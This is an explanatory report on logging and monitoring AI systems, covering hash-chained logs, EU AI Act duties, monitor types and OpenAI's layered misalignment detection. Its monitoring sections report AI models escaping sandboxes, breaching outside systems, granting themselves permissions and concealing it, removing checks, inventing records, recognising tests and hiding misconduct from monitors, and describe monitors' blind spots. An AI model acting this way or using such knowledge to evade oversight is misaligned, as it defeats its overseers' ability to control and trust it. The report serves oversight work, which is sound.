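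Whether it is practical to save a copy of the model with every decision depends on the model's size. A small credit model might take up one megabyte, so a lender making 5,400 decisions a day would need 5.4 gigabytes of storage a day. A language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so the same number of decisions would need about 76 terabytes a day.

An operator can reduce storage by letting the large model learn in the background while a saved copy, replaced once a day, makes all the decisions. Six months of daily copies take up about 2.6 terabytes, and every decision can be traced to the exact version that made it. However, what the model learns in the morning does not affect decisions until the next day. The operator can also use the saved copies to roll back to an earlier version.

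Another approach is to save the weights occasionally and log every update in between, so that engineers can replay the updates up to the moment of the decision. The replay must use the same data in the same order and the same random numbers. Even then, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different weights, so engineers need to test the replay before they rely on it.

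An agent's memory is usually small enough to copy whenever it changes. The log entry should point to that copy, since the agent may overwrite the live file within minutes. Web pages and databases also change, so the log should record the tool's reply as well as the address it came from. Even restoring the whole state may not reproduce an error, because language models choose words partly at random. Investigators may have to repeat the step many times and count how often the error returns.

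Many organisations do not hold the weights of the models they use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that uses another company's model. It describes gaps in what the supplier tells the company building the system, even though the builder is responsible for the system's compliance. Such a company can log the supplier's version name, but it cannot restore a withdrawn version unless the contract provides for it.

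### Making alterations visible

People sometimes have reasons to change a log afterwards. A lender facing a complaint might want a score to look better or worse than it was. Hash chaining lets an outsider detect such changes, though it does not prevent them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same value. With SHA-256, a widely used function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same hash. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries, the system computes each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

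hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The system begins with a fixed, published value, h₀.
2. It combines h₀ with the first entry, computes h₁ and stores h₁ beside that entry.
3. It combines h₁ with the second entry to get h₂, and continues in the same way.
4. Every hour or every day, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the organisation's control, such as an auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes all the hashes from h₀ and compares them with the stored ones and with those she has received.

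In a toy version, each entry consists of one risk score. The starting hash is 100, and each new hash is the remainder when 31 × the previous hash + the score is divided by 997.

| Entry | True score | True hash | Altered score | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 121 | 9 | 118 |
| 2 | 7 | 767 | 7 | 674 |
| 3 | 15 | 861 | 15 | 969 |

If an employee changes only the score, the log still shows a hash of 121, but the entry now hashes to 118. If she recomputes the whole chain, the log becomes consistent again, but its final hash is 969, while the auditor holds 861. With the toy function, she could easily adjust another score to compensate, but SHA-256 makes such an adjustment infeasible to find.

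The chain protects an entry only after the auditor receives a hash that covers it. Until then, an insider can rewrite or delete it. The chain also doesn't reveal entries that were false when the system wrote them, or entries that the system never wrote. The log of flags from Anthropic's contractor platforms could have passed every hash check while the classifiers were off. To find missing entries, an organisation has to compare the log with an independent count, such as the number of refusal letters it sent.

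### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes three logging duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to keep any logs it controls. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same and to monitor the system's operation.

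Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions that have to keep records under EU financial services law store the logs as part of those records.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, explains that Article 12 logs serve to detect risks and major modifications, and to let providers follow the system after release and deployers monitor its use. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, such as a bank's credit model, the bank has to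 work out for itself which fields are needed.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for Annex I products where product law already gives equal protection.

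If a type of system is lawfully on the market before its start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore go on using a credit model from 2027 for years without having to keep a log under these articles. The postponement does not settle whether gradual learning can add up to a significant change of design, a question that matters a great deal for self-learning systems.

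Some failures also take longer than six months to surface. Anthropic learned of its January 2026 break-in about seven months afterwards. When it found the classifier gap in April 2026, it would have had no contractor transcripts from before October 2025 if it had deleted them after six months. Loans take years to repay, so a lender that keeps inputs only for the legal minimum will often delete them before it knows the outcome.

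### The logging standards

Two unfinished standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft text, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development. A later project page from DIN, the German standards institute, titled *Artificial intelligence*, cites it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a final draft. The standard therefore appears close to publication, if it has not already been published.

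The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, builds on the international one and connects it to the Act. It entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews such a standard and can have it cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Even if CEN-CENELEC publishes on time, only about six months will remain before December 2027 for the review and for companies to adapt.

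According to VDE's summary, the international draft calls for logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. Entries record times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of the remaining content concerns technical errors, including their codes and severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. A wrongful refusal can occur without a technical error, so a bank that logged only errors would miss the case of the wrongly matched late payment. The draft sets no fixed layout, although an annex includes a sample data structure. It also calls for safeguards against drift and faulty data in systems that learn continuously.

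### Privacy and the size of the log

The argument for keeping full logs is that investigators rarely know in advance which details will matter. Anthropic could examine its contractor traffic only because the complete transcripts survived. But a bank's log contains incomes and debts, and an agent's transcript adds payslips, e-mails and the names of people who never applied for anything, such as the manager who signed the letter. Because an agent gathers material from many places, one stolen log could expose more than any of the databases the agent drew on. The log also records how long each reviewer spent on a case, which an employer might start using to rate staff.

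The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the personal data organisations can process to what their purpose requires, and limits how long they can keep it. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the amended AI Act that data protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act, so a duty to keep logs does not allow organisations to keep everything. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on data protection, warns that meeting the AI Act's requirements is often necessary for data protection but rarely sufficient. It still recommends logs for finding faults after release, so organisations need ways to keep the useful parts while exposing less personal data.

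Redaction removes names, account numbers and other details from the log. A monitor that looks for slow responses or odd tool calls can work well without those details, but redaction can also remove evidence. If the log had blanked out every identifying detail, nobody could have discovered that a late payment belonged to someone else with the same name. Replacing names with codes, and keeping the key elsewhere, preserves the link between a record and a person for the few cases that need it.

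Limiting access to the log addresses another part of the risk. An automated monitor can read every entry, while reviewers open only the entries it flags and a random sample. The log can record who opened each entry, and developers can receive redacted copies. These limits do not help if an attacker obtains the full log, so deletion dates also matter.

Checks for discrimination are harder, because a bank cannot compare refusal rates by ethnic origin without data on ethnic origin. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must replace names with codes, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

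Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks every later check. To allow deletion, the system can keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. It should add a long random number to the data before hashing, because otherwise someone could work out a hidden income by hashing every plausible figure. When the deletion date arrives, the organisation deletes the data and the random number, and the chain still verifies.

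A bank might keep full inputs for a year, then keep only coded scores, decisions and outcomes until the loans end. Self-learning systems complicate this plan because their saved memory may contain an applicant's details, and their saved weights may carry traces of those details from training. These copies need deletion dates too, and once they are deleted, nobody can rerun the decisions the system made with them.

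## How automated monitors find risk in a log

An automated monitor looks for faults by comparing a log entry with a written rule, the system's usual behaviour, past mistakes, or evidence from outside the log. Organisations can run the comparisons that need the fewest resources on every entry, and usually save the most demanding ones for entries that already look suspicious.

The income-checking agent's mistake is a good test case because it looks ordinary. In entry 48,390, the agent raised an applicant's monthly income from $2,900 to $3,400, although her employer's letter gave $3,040. The bank's action monitor read the step and did not flag it.

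### Fixed rules and limits

A fixed rule takes a few fields from an entry, compares them with values that someone chose in advance, and returns a pass or a flag. Suppose the bank's action monitor applies three rules:

- Flag any change to a field other than income.
- Flag any change the agent makes before it has opened a supporting document.
- Flag any change of more than 20% in either direction.

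The entry passes all three. The agent changed only the income, it had opened the letter, and $500 is 17.2% of $2,900.

Rules take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can check why a rule raised a flag. They suit limits that always hold, such as a ceiling on payments, but they miss any harm that stays within the limits. A 15% limit would have flagged this entry, but it would also have flagged every applicant who had recently had a large pay rise. The bank could instead write a rule that extracts the figure from the letter and compares it with the database, but that would work only for letters in a layout the program recognises.

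### Statistical outlier scores

An outlier score measures how far an entry lies from the usual pattern, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions first. The monitor takes a number from the entry, x, along with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the same number in past entries, and computes

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ.

If the agent's earlier changes raised incomes by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, this entry's score is (17.2 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 2.5. A bank that flags scores above 3 or below −3 would not flag it. A threshold of 2 would, but it would also flag about one in 22 ordinary changes if those changes follow a bell curve.

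A score can also combine several measures, and so find entries in which each number is normal but the combination is not. For two measures with scores z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ, the distance D from the usual pattern is given by

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

Income and tax rise together, so suppose their correlation ρ is 0.9. A payslip with an income 1.5 standard deviations above average and a tax deduction one standard deviation below average has a D of about 5.6, though neither figure would stand out alone. A score like this might expose a forger who raised the income on a payslip and forgot to raise the tax.

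Outlier scores miss harm that happens often. If the agent misread letters every week, its misreadings would be part of the average. Similarly, if a lender had always refused too many women, another refusal would not stand out as unusual. These scores also flag events that are rare but harmless. An applicant whose pay really did rise by 17.2% would get the same score of 2.5 as the misread letter.

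### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from entries that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. In one of the simplest kinds, training gives each feature of an entry a weight, and the monitor adds up the weighted features and converts the sum s into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose the bank trains a classifier on past income checks that its reviewers either confirmed or corrected. The sum for this entry starts at −4.0. The size of the change, which has a weight of 5.0, adds 0.86. Payslips from different employers add 1.2, and having only one document to support the new figure adds 0.9. The total of −1.04 gives a probability of 26%. If the bank flags anything above 20%, the entry now goes to a reviewer.

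The classifier flagged a risky combination that no rule covered, but it did not compare the letter with the database, so it did not find the error. The reviewer who receives the flag has to make that comparison. If the score is accurate, she will find nothing wrong in about three out of four such entries.

A classifier also learns to pass mistakes similar to those reviewers missed, because the missed ones count as harmless in its training data. Serious harms may be so rare that it has only a few examples to learn from. The warning signs it learns can also become outdated. If the bank starts lending to people with several part-time jobs, for example, payslips from different employers are no longer a warning sign.

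### Probes that read a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A simple probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as the bank's classifier. If a layer has 4,000 activations, the probe needs 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model may need billions.

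The argument for probes is that activations may contain information that the model's output leaves out. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the information behind a tool call is in the activations before the model makes the call. A probe could therefore flag the call before it happens.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained models to give wrong answers in one narrow field. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, later suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money. The researchers found a pattern of activations that grew stronger when models behaved this way. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it, which suggests that the pattern helps cause the behaviour. They proposed using it as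 an early warning during training.

A model's internal activity has also contradicted its own account of its actions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it a permission it should not have had. The model then removed the traces and described the removal as tidying up. Anthropic's researchers saw internal patterns that they associate with concealment and strategic manipulation. Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare.

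The researchers also used a tool that translates activations into English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the translations indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, but in most cases its written reasoning almost never mentioned one. The translations are hard to verify because Anthropic trained the tool to produce text from which a second program could rebuild the activations, and text can allow that without being true in every detail.

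The main weakness of probes, as with other classifiers, is that they may fail on cases unlike their training examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested probes with little training data and on cases that differed from the training set. Adding a task-specific prompt improved the probes significantly, especially in those two situations.

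*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, another LessWrong essay, raises the more basic objection that being able to interpret something inside a model does not prove that doing so improves safety more than watching what the model does. To answer this objection, a developer would have to measure how many harmful transcripts a probe catches that a transcript reader misses at the same false alarm rate.

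A probe for deception would probably find nothing in entry 48,390, because the agent misread the letter and then reported the figure it had read. The bank might not be able to run a probe, since companies that rent a model from a supplier often have no access to its activations. Decision logs rarely store activations either, so a probe has to run while the model is working or when someone reruns the transcript through the same version of the model.

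### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can act as a monitor if it receives a transcript and written instructions about what counts as harm. It usually gives a verdict, a severity rating and an explanation. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, an organisation can describe a new kind of harm in a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples.

A monitor of this kind could detect the mismatch between the $3,040 in run 77's letter and the $3,400 in the database request, but only if it is given the run's full text, including the letter. None of the monitors that cost less to run identified this mismatch.

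*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an early large-scale example of automated monitoring. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read the sessions of its employees' coding agents after they ended, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. The monitor looked for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules and sent suspicious cases to people.

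A transcript reader can also search for harm that nobody has described. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse. The models then consider whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and group the results into common themes. This can reveal a problem that no rule covers, but only if users notice it and react. The applicant in run 77, for example, would probably not have complained about an error that made her look richer.

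### Agents that investigate

An investigating agent starts from a suspicious entry and gathers further evidence with its own tools. It produces a report on what happened, with the evidence and a recommendation. For entry 48,390, it might work like this:

1. It opens the stored copy of the letter and finds $3,040.
2. It compares the two payslips with the letter and finds that one came from a previous employer.
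3. It opens the saved copy of the agent's memory and reads the notes from 14 earlier checks.
4. It opens the letters from those checks and finds two more in which the agent swapped digits.
5. It reports three wrong incomes and recommends that the bank recalculate all three credit scores.

The transcript reader could have found the first error, but not the other two, because the evidence for those was in other runs. An investigator can also clear a case that only looks bad. For example, breaking into a server is alarming in most transcripts but may be the assigned task in a test of hacking skill.

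An investigation takes minutes instead of milliseconds, and the investigator looks only at what other monitors pass on. It cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded, and a good forgery could still fool it. Because it opens confidential files and may read text written to mislead it, it should work in an isolated environment and be unable to change the records.

### The arithmetic of layers

If a language model costs 5 cents per transcript, reading one million transcripts costs $50,000. If a probe first selects 4% of them, the cost falls to $2,000. To save this money, developers arrange monitors in layers, with the cheapest first. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems in which probes select cases for a language model. These systems look for people misusing a model, not for a model misbehaving on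 its own. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and reads both the question and the answer, while Google DeepMind's covers hacking and reads only the question. Known tricks for getting round the safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time with every method Google DeepMind tried.

Running monitors in sequence reduces false alarms but misses more harmful transcripts. Suppose each of three monitors passes on 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Only 0.1% of the harmless transcripts get through all three (0.1³), but the harmful share falls to about 73% (0.9³). A later monitor cannot recover a transcript that an earlier one dropped, so the first should miss as few harmful transcripts as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.

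### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving people or acting without permission. The system has layers numbered from 0 to 3.

**Layer 0** consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tuned them to catch as many risks as possible, accepting some false alarms. The system also forwards a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a report in Spanish, this is because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

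OpenAI does not use the probes on reinforcement learning runs for the most capable models or on its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.) Everything in these two workloads goes straight to the next layer, a more expensive monitor. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the "sensitivity of the probes" but does not explain further.

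**Layer 1** is a model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. For the two workloads that skip the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI plans to run these checks at least every 30 minutes.

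**Layer 2** is an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history, find out what a test was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in isolation. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that require someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running risky software). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

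**Layer 3** covers sensitive workloads: training runs, evaluations and internal Codex use. Here the system compares the transcript with network logs, other technical records and earlier incidents. A network log shows which addresses an agent contacted, even if they are missing from its transcript. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. In workloads without this layer, the layer 2 investigator can send the alert itself.

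When staff have switched on urgent notifications, the most serious alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some also pause the workload automatically.

The random 5% sample is more useful for uncovering recurring problems than for stopping a single incident. If the probes could not detect a certain kind of misbehaviour, each case would have a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. After 60 cases, the chance that at least one had reached it would be about 95%. In the example of one million transcripts, the sample would also more than double the number to review, adding 48,000 to the 40,000 that the probes flagged.

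Diario TI reports that the system covers every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced release at the start of October 2026. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of somewhat weaker models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports coverage of most internal and external settings for the company's leading models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

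A modified version monitors some customers' use of the most capable models. Where the product supports it, it can pause the conversation and ask the user to review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This version does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

### The replay and the September case

OpenAI tested the new system on a recording of its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop them.

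OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also studied the incident before it expanded the monitors, so success on this recording is weak evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar incidents. A replay tests whether the monitors would have sent an alert, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

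The September case is better evidence because the system was running live. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from an environment that should have had no access. It used DNS, the service that looks up the network addresses of websites. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says OpenAI had misconfigured this service. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its leading models while it strengthened the barriers.

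One detected escape does not show how often the monitors catch escapes, though, because any they missed might still be unknown. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but according to Diario TI the post gives no detection rates. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in mid-2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but Diario TI reports that one fix was still under way on 29 October.

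### Harms nobody described in advance

Rules, classifiers and written instructions all depend on someone anticipating the harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example that few people would have predicted. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A rule against sending data to outsiders would not have caught this. A probe for deception would also have missed it if the agent sincerely believed it was following an instruction.

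Random sampling can find such cases if they recur. OpenAI also tries to provoke them before they occur in real use. It gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds, and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into repeatable tests. Auditing adds to the list of known harms, but the agents may also overlook a harm that depends on an unusual user or situation.

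### Missing context

In the July incident, the agents' assignment was to find and exploit software flaws, so a hacking command alone was not evidence of misconduct, but a target outside the test was. A monitor given the command without the assignment or the network address could not have distinguished permitted hacking from misconduct.

More context takes more computation to process, and it is sometimes unavailable to the monitor. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, and Diario TI reports that this can limit what the external monitor can access. A bank that redacts its log may also limit its monitor's context.

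### Monitors that accept the system's own reasons

A transcript contains an agent's actions and its explanations for them, and a convincing explanation can lead a monitor to miss something it would otherwise have correctly flagged. This happened when Anthropic tested monitors on the PyPI incident. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) also reports that an outside tester could mislead Anthropic's monitors with very simple attempts at persuasion.

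Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would remove this risk, but it would also remove evidence. OpenAI points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full transcript, then investigate any case where their results differ.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models. Training can make this worse if it reduces a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI says it has seen this happen, so when a training example triggers its misalignment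 monitors, it leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This avoids teaching the model to hide misconduct, but the model can still be rewarded for the behaviour that the monitors flagged.

### Similar models with the same blind spots

If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful entries and their errors are independent, only 4% of those entries will get past both. If they always miss the same entries, the second monitor catches nothing the first one missed. Models with similar training are likely to fall between these two cases, and the same problem arises when a monitor resembles the system it is checking.

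A simple check that works differently from the agent's language model can be more useful than a second copy of that model, even though it takes less compute. Suppose the employer's letter is a poor scan, and the agent's model reads $3,040 as $3,400. A monitor built on the same model may make the same mistake and report that the figures match. If the letter also gives an annual salary of $36,480, a simple program can find the error by dividing that figure by 12.

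Choosing a different model for the monitor can mean using a weaker one. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two related models, although OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. Sol was also one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so a monitor built on it may be checking copies of itself. Anthropic's internal monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, which makes them less exact copies, but they may fail to follow what a stronger model is doing. A developer could compare candidates by running them on the same known incidents and recording which ones each monitor misses. The combination with the fewest incidents that all its monitors miss may not include the best single monitor.

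### Workloads left uncovered

The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. To measure the extent of the models' hacking skills, the company had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

Leaving the evaluations uncovered was understandable, because blocking hacking commands would have defeated the purpose of the test. But a monitor that only reads and raises alerts does not interfere with a measurement in the same way. Tests and training runs may need monitoring more than ordinary use does, because developers run them on models whose behaviour they do not yet know.

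Monitoring only a small sample of a workload can leave it almost as exposed as not monitoring it at all. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, and that this traffic included the break-ins during its own hacking tests. At that rate, a random sample would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six runs that Anthropic first identified.

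## From alert to human decision

A flag does not correct a wrong income or stop an agent. Someone has to receive it, judge it and act on it, and an organisation can lose a correct flag at each of those steps. Suppose the bank had run its trained classifier on entry 48,390, in which the agent entered a monthly income of $3,400 although the employer's letter gave $3,040. The flag would then become a decision as follows:

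1. The classifier estimates a 26% chance that the entry is harmful. The bank's threshold is 20%, so the software flags it.
2. A ranking program puts the flag ninth among that day's alerts, because the error would affect only one loan.
3. The alert waits in a queue until a reviewer is free.
4. The reviewer opens the stored letter and sees that the two figures differ.
5. She corrects the income and orders a new credit score.
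6. She records what she found, what she changed and why, so that the bank can later count how many flags were right.

### Why most flags are false alarms

If p is the share of entries that are harmful, d the monitor's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

In a log of 1,000,000 entries, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 90 harmful entries and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%. A less accurate monitor reached 29% precision on the smaller log used earlier because one entry in 100 was harmful there, compared with one in 10,000 here.

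The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that an entry is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate (d ÷ f), which is 90 for this monitor, so the odds become about 1 to 111. For half the flags to be right, d ÷ f would have to be 9,999. A monitor with a 90% detection rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009% to reach that.

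Few monitors are that good, so organisations add a second stage. Suppose a language model reads the 10,089 flagged entries and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful entries | Harmless entries | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 81 | 200 | 29% |

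Reviewers now have 281 flags to read, 81 of them harmful. If they had read 500 random entries instead, they would have found 0.05 harmful ones on average, or one for every 20 such samples. They will not see another 19 harmful entries, because the monitor did not flag them.

Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the second stage's error rates have to be measured on entries the first monitor flagged. If the second stage kept 10% of the harmless flags instead of 2%, reviewers would get about 1,080 flags and precision would fall to 7.5%.

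A 1% false-positive rate is realistic for a system in use. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a check that Anthropic has run since June 2026, in which Claude assesses a conversation's safety right after replying. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 1% on the model Claude Fable 5. The check finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the conversations flagged at these rates would be harmful. The 78% figure excludes harmful conversations that both systems miss, so the true detection rate could be lower.

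### Setting the threshold and ordering the queue

The best threshold depends in principle on how harmful misses and false alarms are, but reviewers' time also limits the choice. Suppose the million entries cover one week and the review team can read 500 entries a week. The table shows what the second stage would pass on at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful flags | Harmless flags | Total to read |
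|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Medium | 81 | 200 | 281 |
| Low | 87 | 800 | 887 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 197 flags, of which about one in seven is harmful. Lowering it again, to low, adds another 606, of which only about one in 100 is harmful. Overall precision at the low threshold is still almost 10%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would not notice how few harmful entries the extra flags catch. This team could not read all 887 flags at the low threshold anyway. At the medium threshold, it has 219 readings left for entries that no monitor flagged.

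A simple way to rank flags in the queue is to multiply the chance of harm by the amount of harm that a quick decision could still prevent. If the wrong income would cost the bank about $500, the flag on entry 48,390 scores 26% of that, or $130. A flag with a 2% chance of being right, but on a $200,000 payment that has not left the bank, scores $4,000 and should come first. Once the bank can no longer recover the payment, the flag becomes less urgent, though someone still has to find out what happened. Anthropic's self-assessment supplies some of the information for this ranking. According to Business Today, it can include the reason for the flag, the type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused the request.

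When reviewers work strictly by rank and the queue never empties, nobody reads the flags at the bottom, so the organisation will not find out if the ranking program underrates some kind of harm. Reviewers can avoid this by reading a few randomly chosen flags from the lower part of the queue each week.

Grouping related flags also shortens the queue. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a service that Anthropic opened to business customers on 23 November 2026. It looks for misuse spread over several requests and combines what it finds into a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the case's status and the transcripts involved. The customer's own security team, which knows what the agents were supposed to be doing, reads the transcripts and makes the decision. Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but cannot read the customer's prompts or Claude's answers, so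 it depends on the team's reports to learn whether its flags were right.

### How long a flag waits

If more flags arrive than reviewers can handle, the queue grows every week. A team that can read 250 flags a week but receives 281 falls 31 further behind each week. After a year it has a backlog of about 1,600, and a new flag waits more than six weeks unless someone moves it to the front.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the total delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and monitors, and they propose that companies report the total to governments. OpenAI's monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and a review began almost at once, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half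 hours later. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, so most of the possible improvement was in how people responded after seeing the alert.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, nearly all reviews happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. A week is soon enough to find a recurring fault, but not to stop an incident like the malicious PyPI package, which was online for about an hour. Detection can take even longer. Rep. Casar's office points out that one of Anthropic's break-ins in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months.

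A sudden incident can also produce flags faster than usual. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a team that reads 50 flags a week and receives 5,000, which would take it 100 weeks to clear. They accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency but doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

### How many flags people read at AI companies

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues take the first figure from the company's September 2026 article on measuring the pace of AI development and the second from its August risk report. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), which also takes the figure of 50 from the risk report, a second automated stage removes false alarms before people read the transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the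 weekly total must be 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read at most one in a million.

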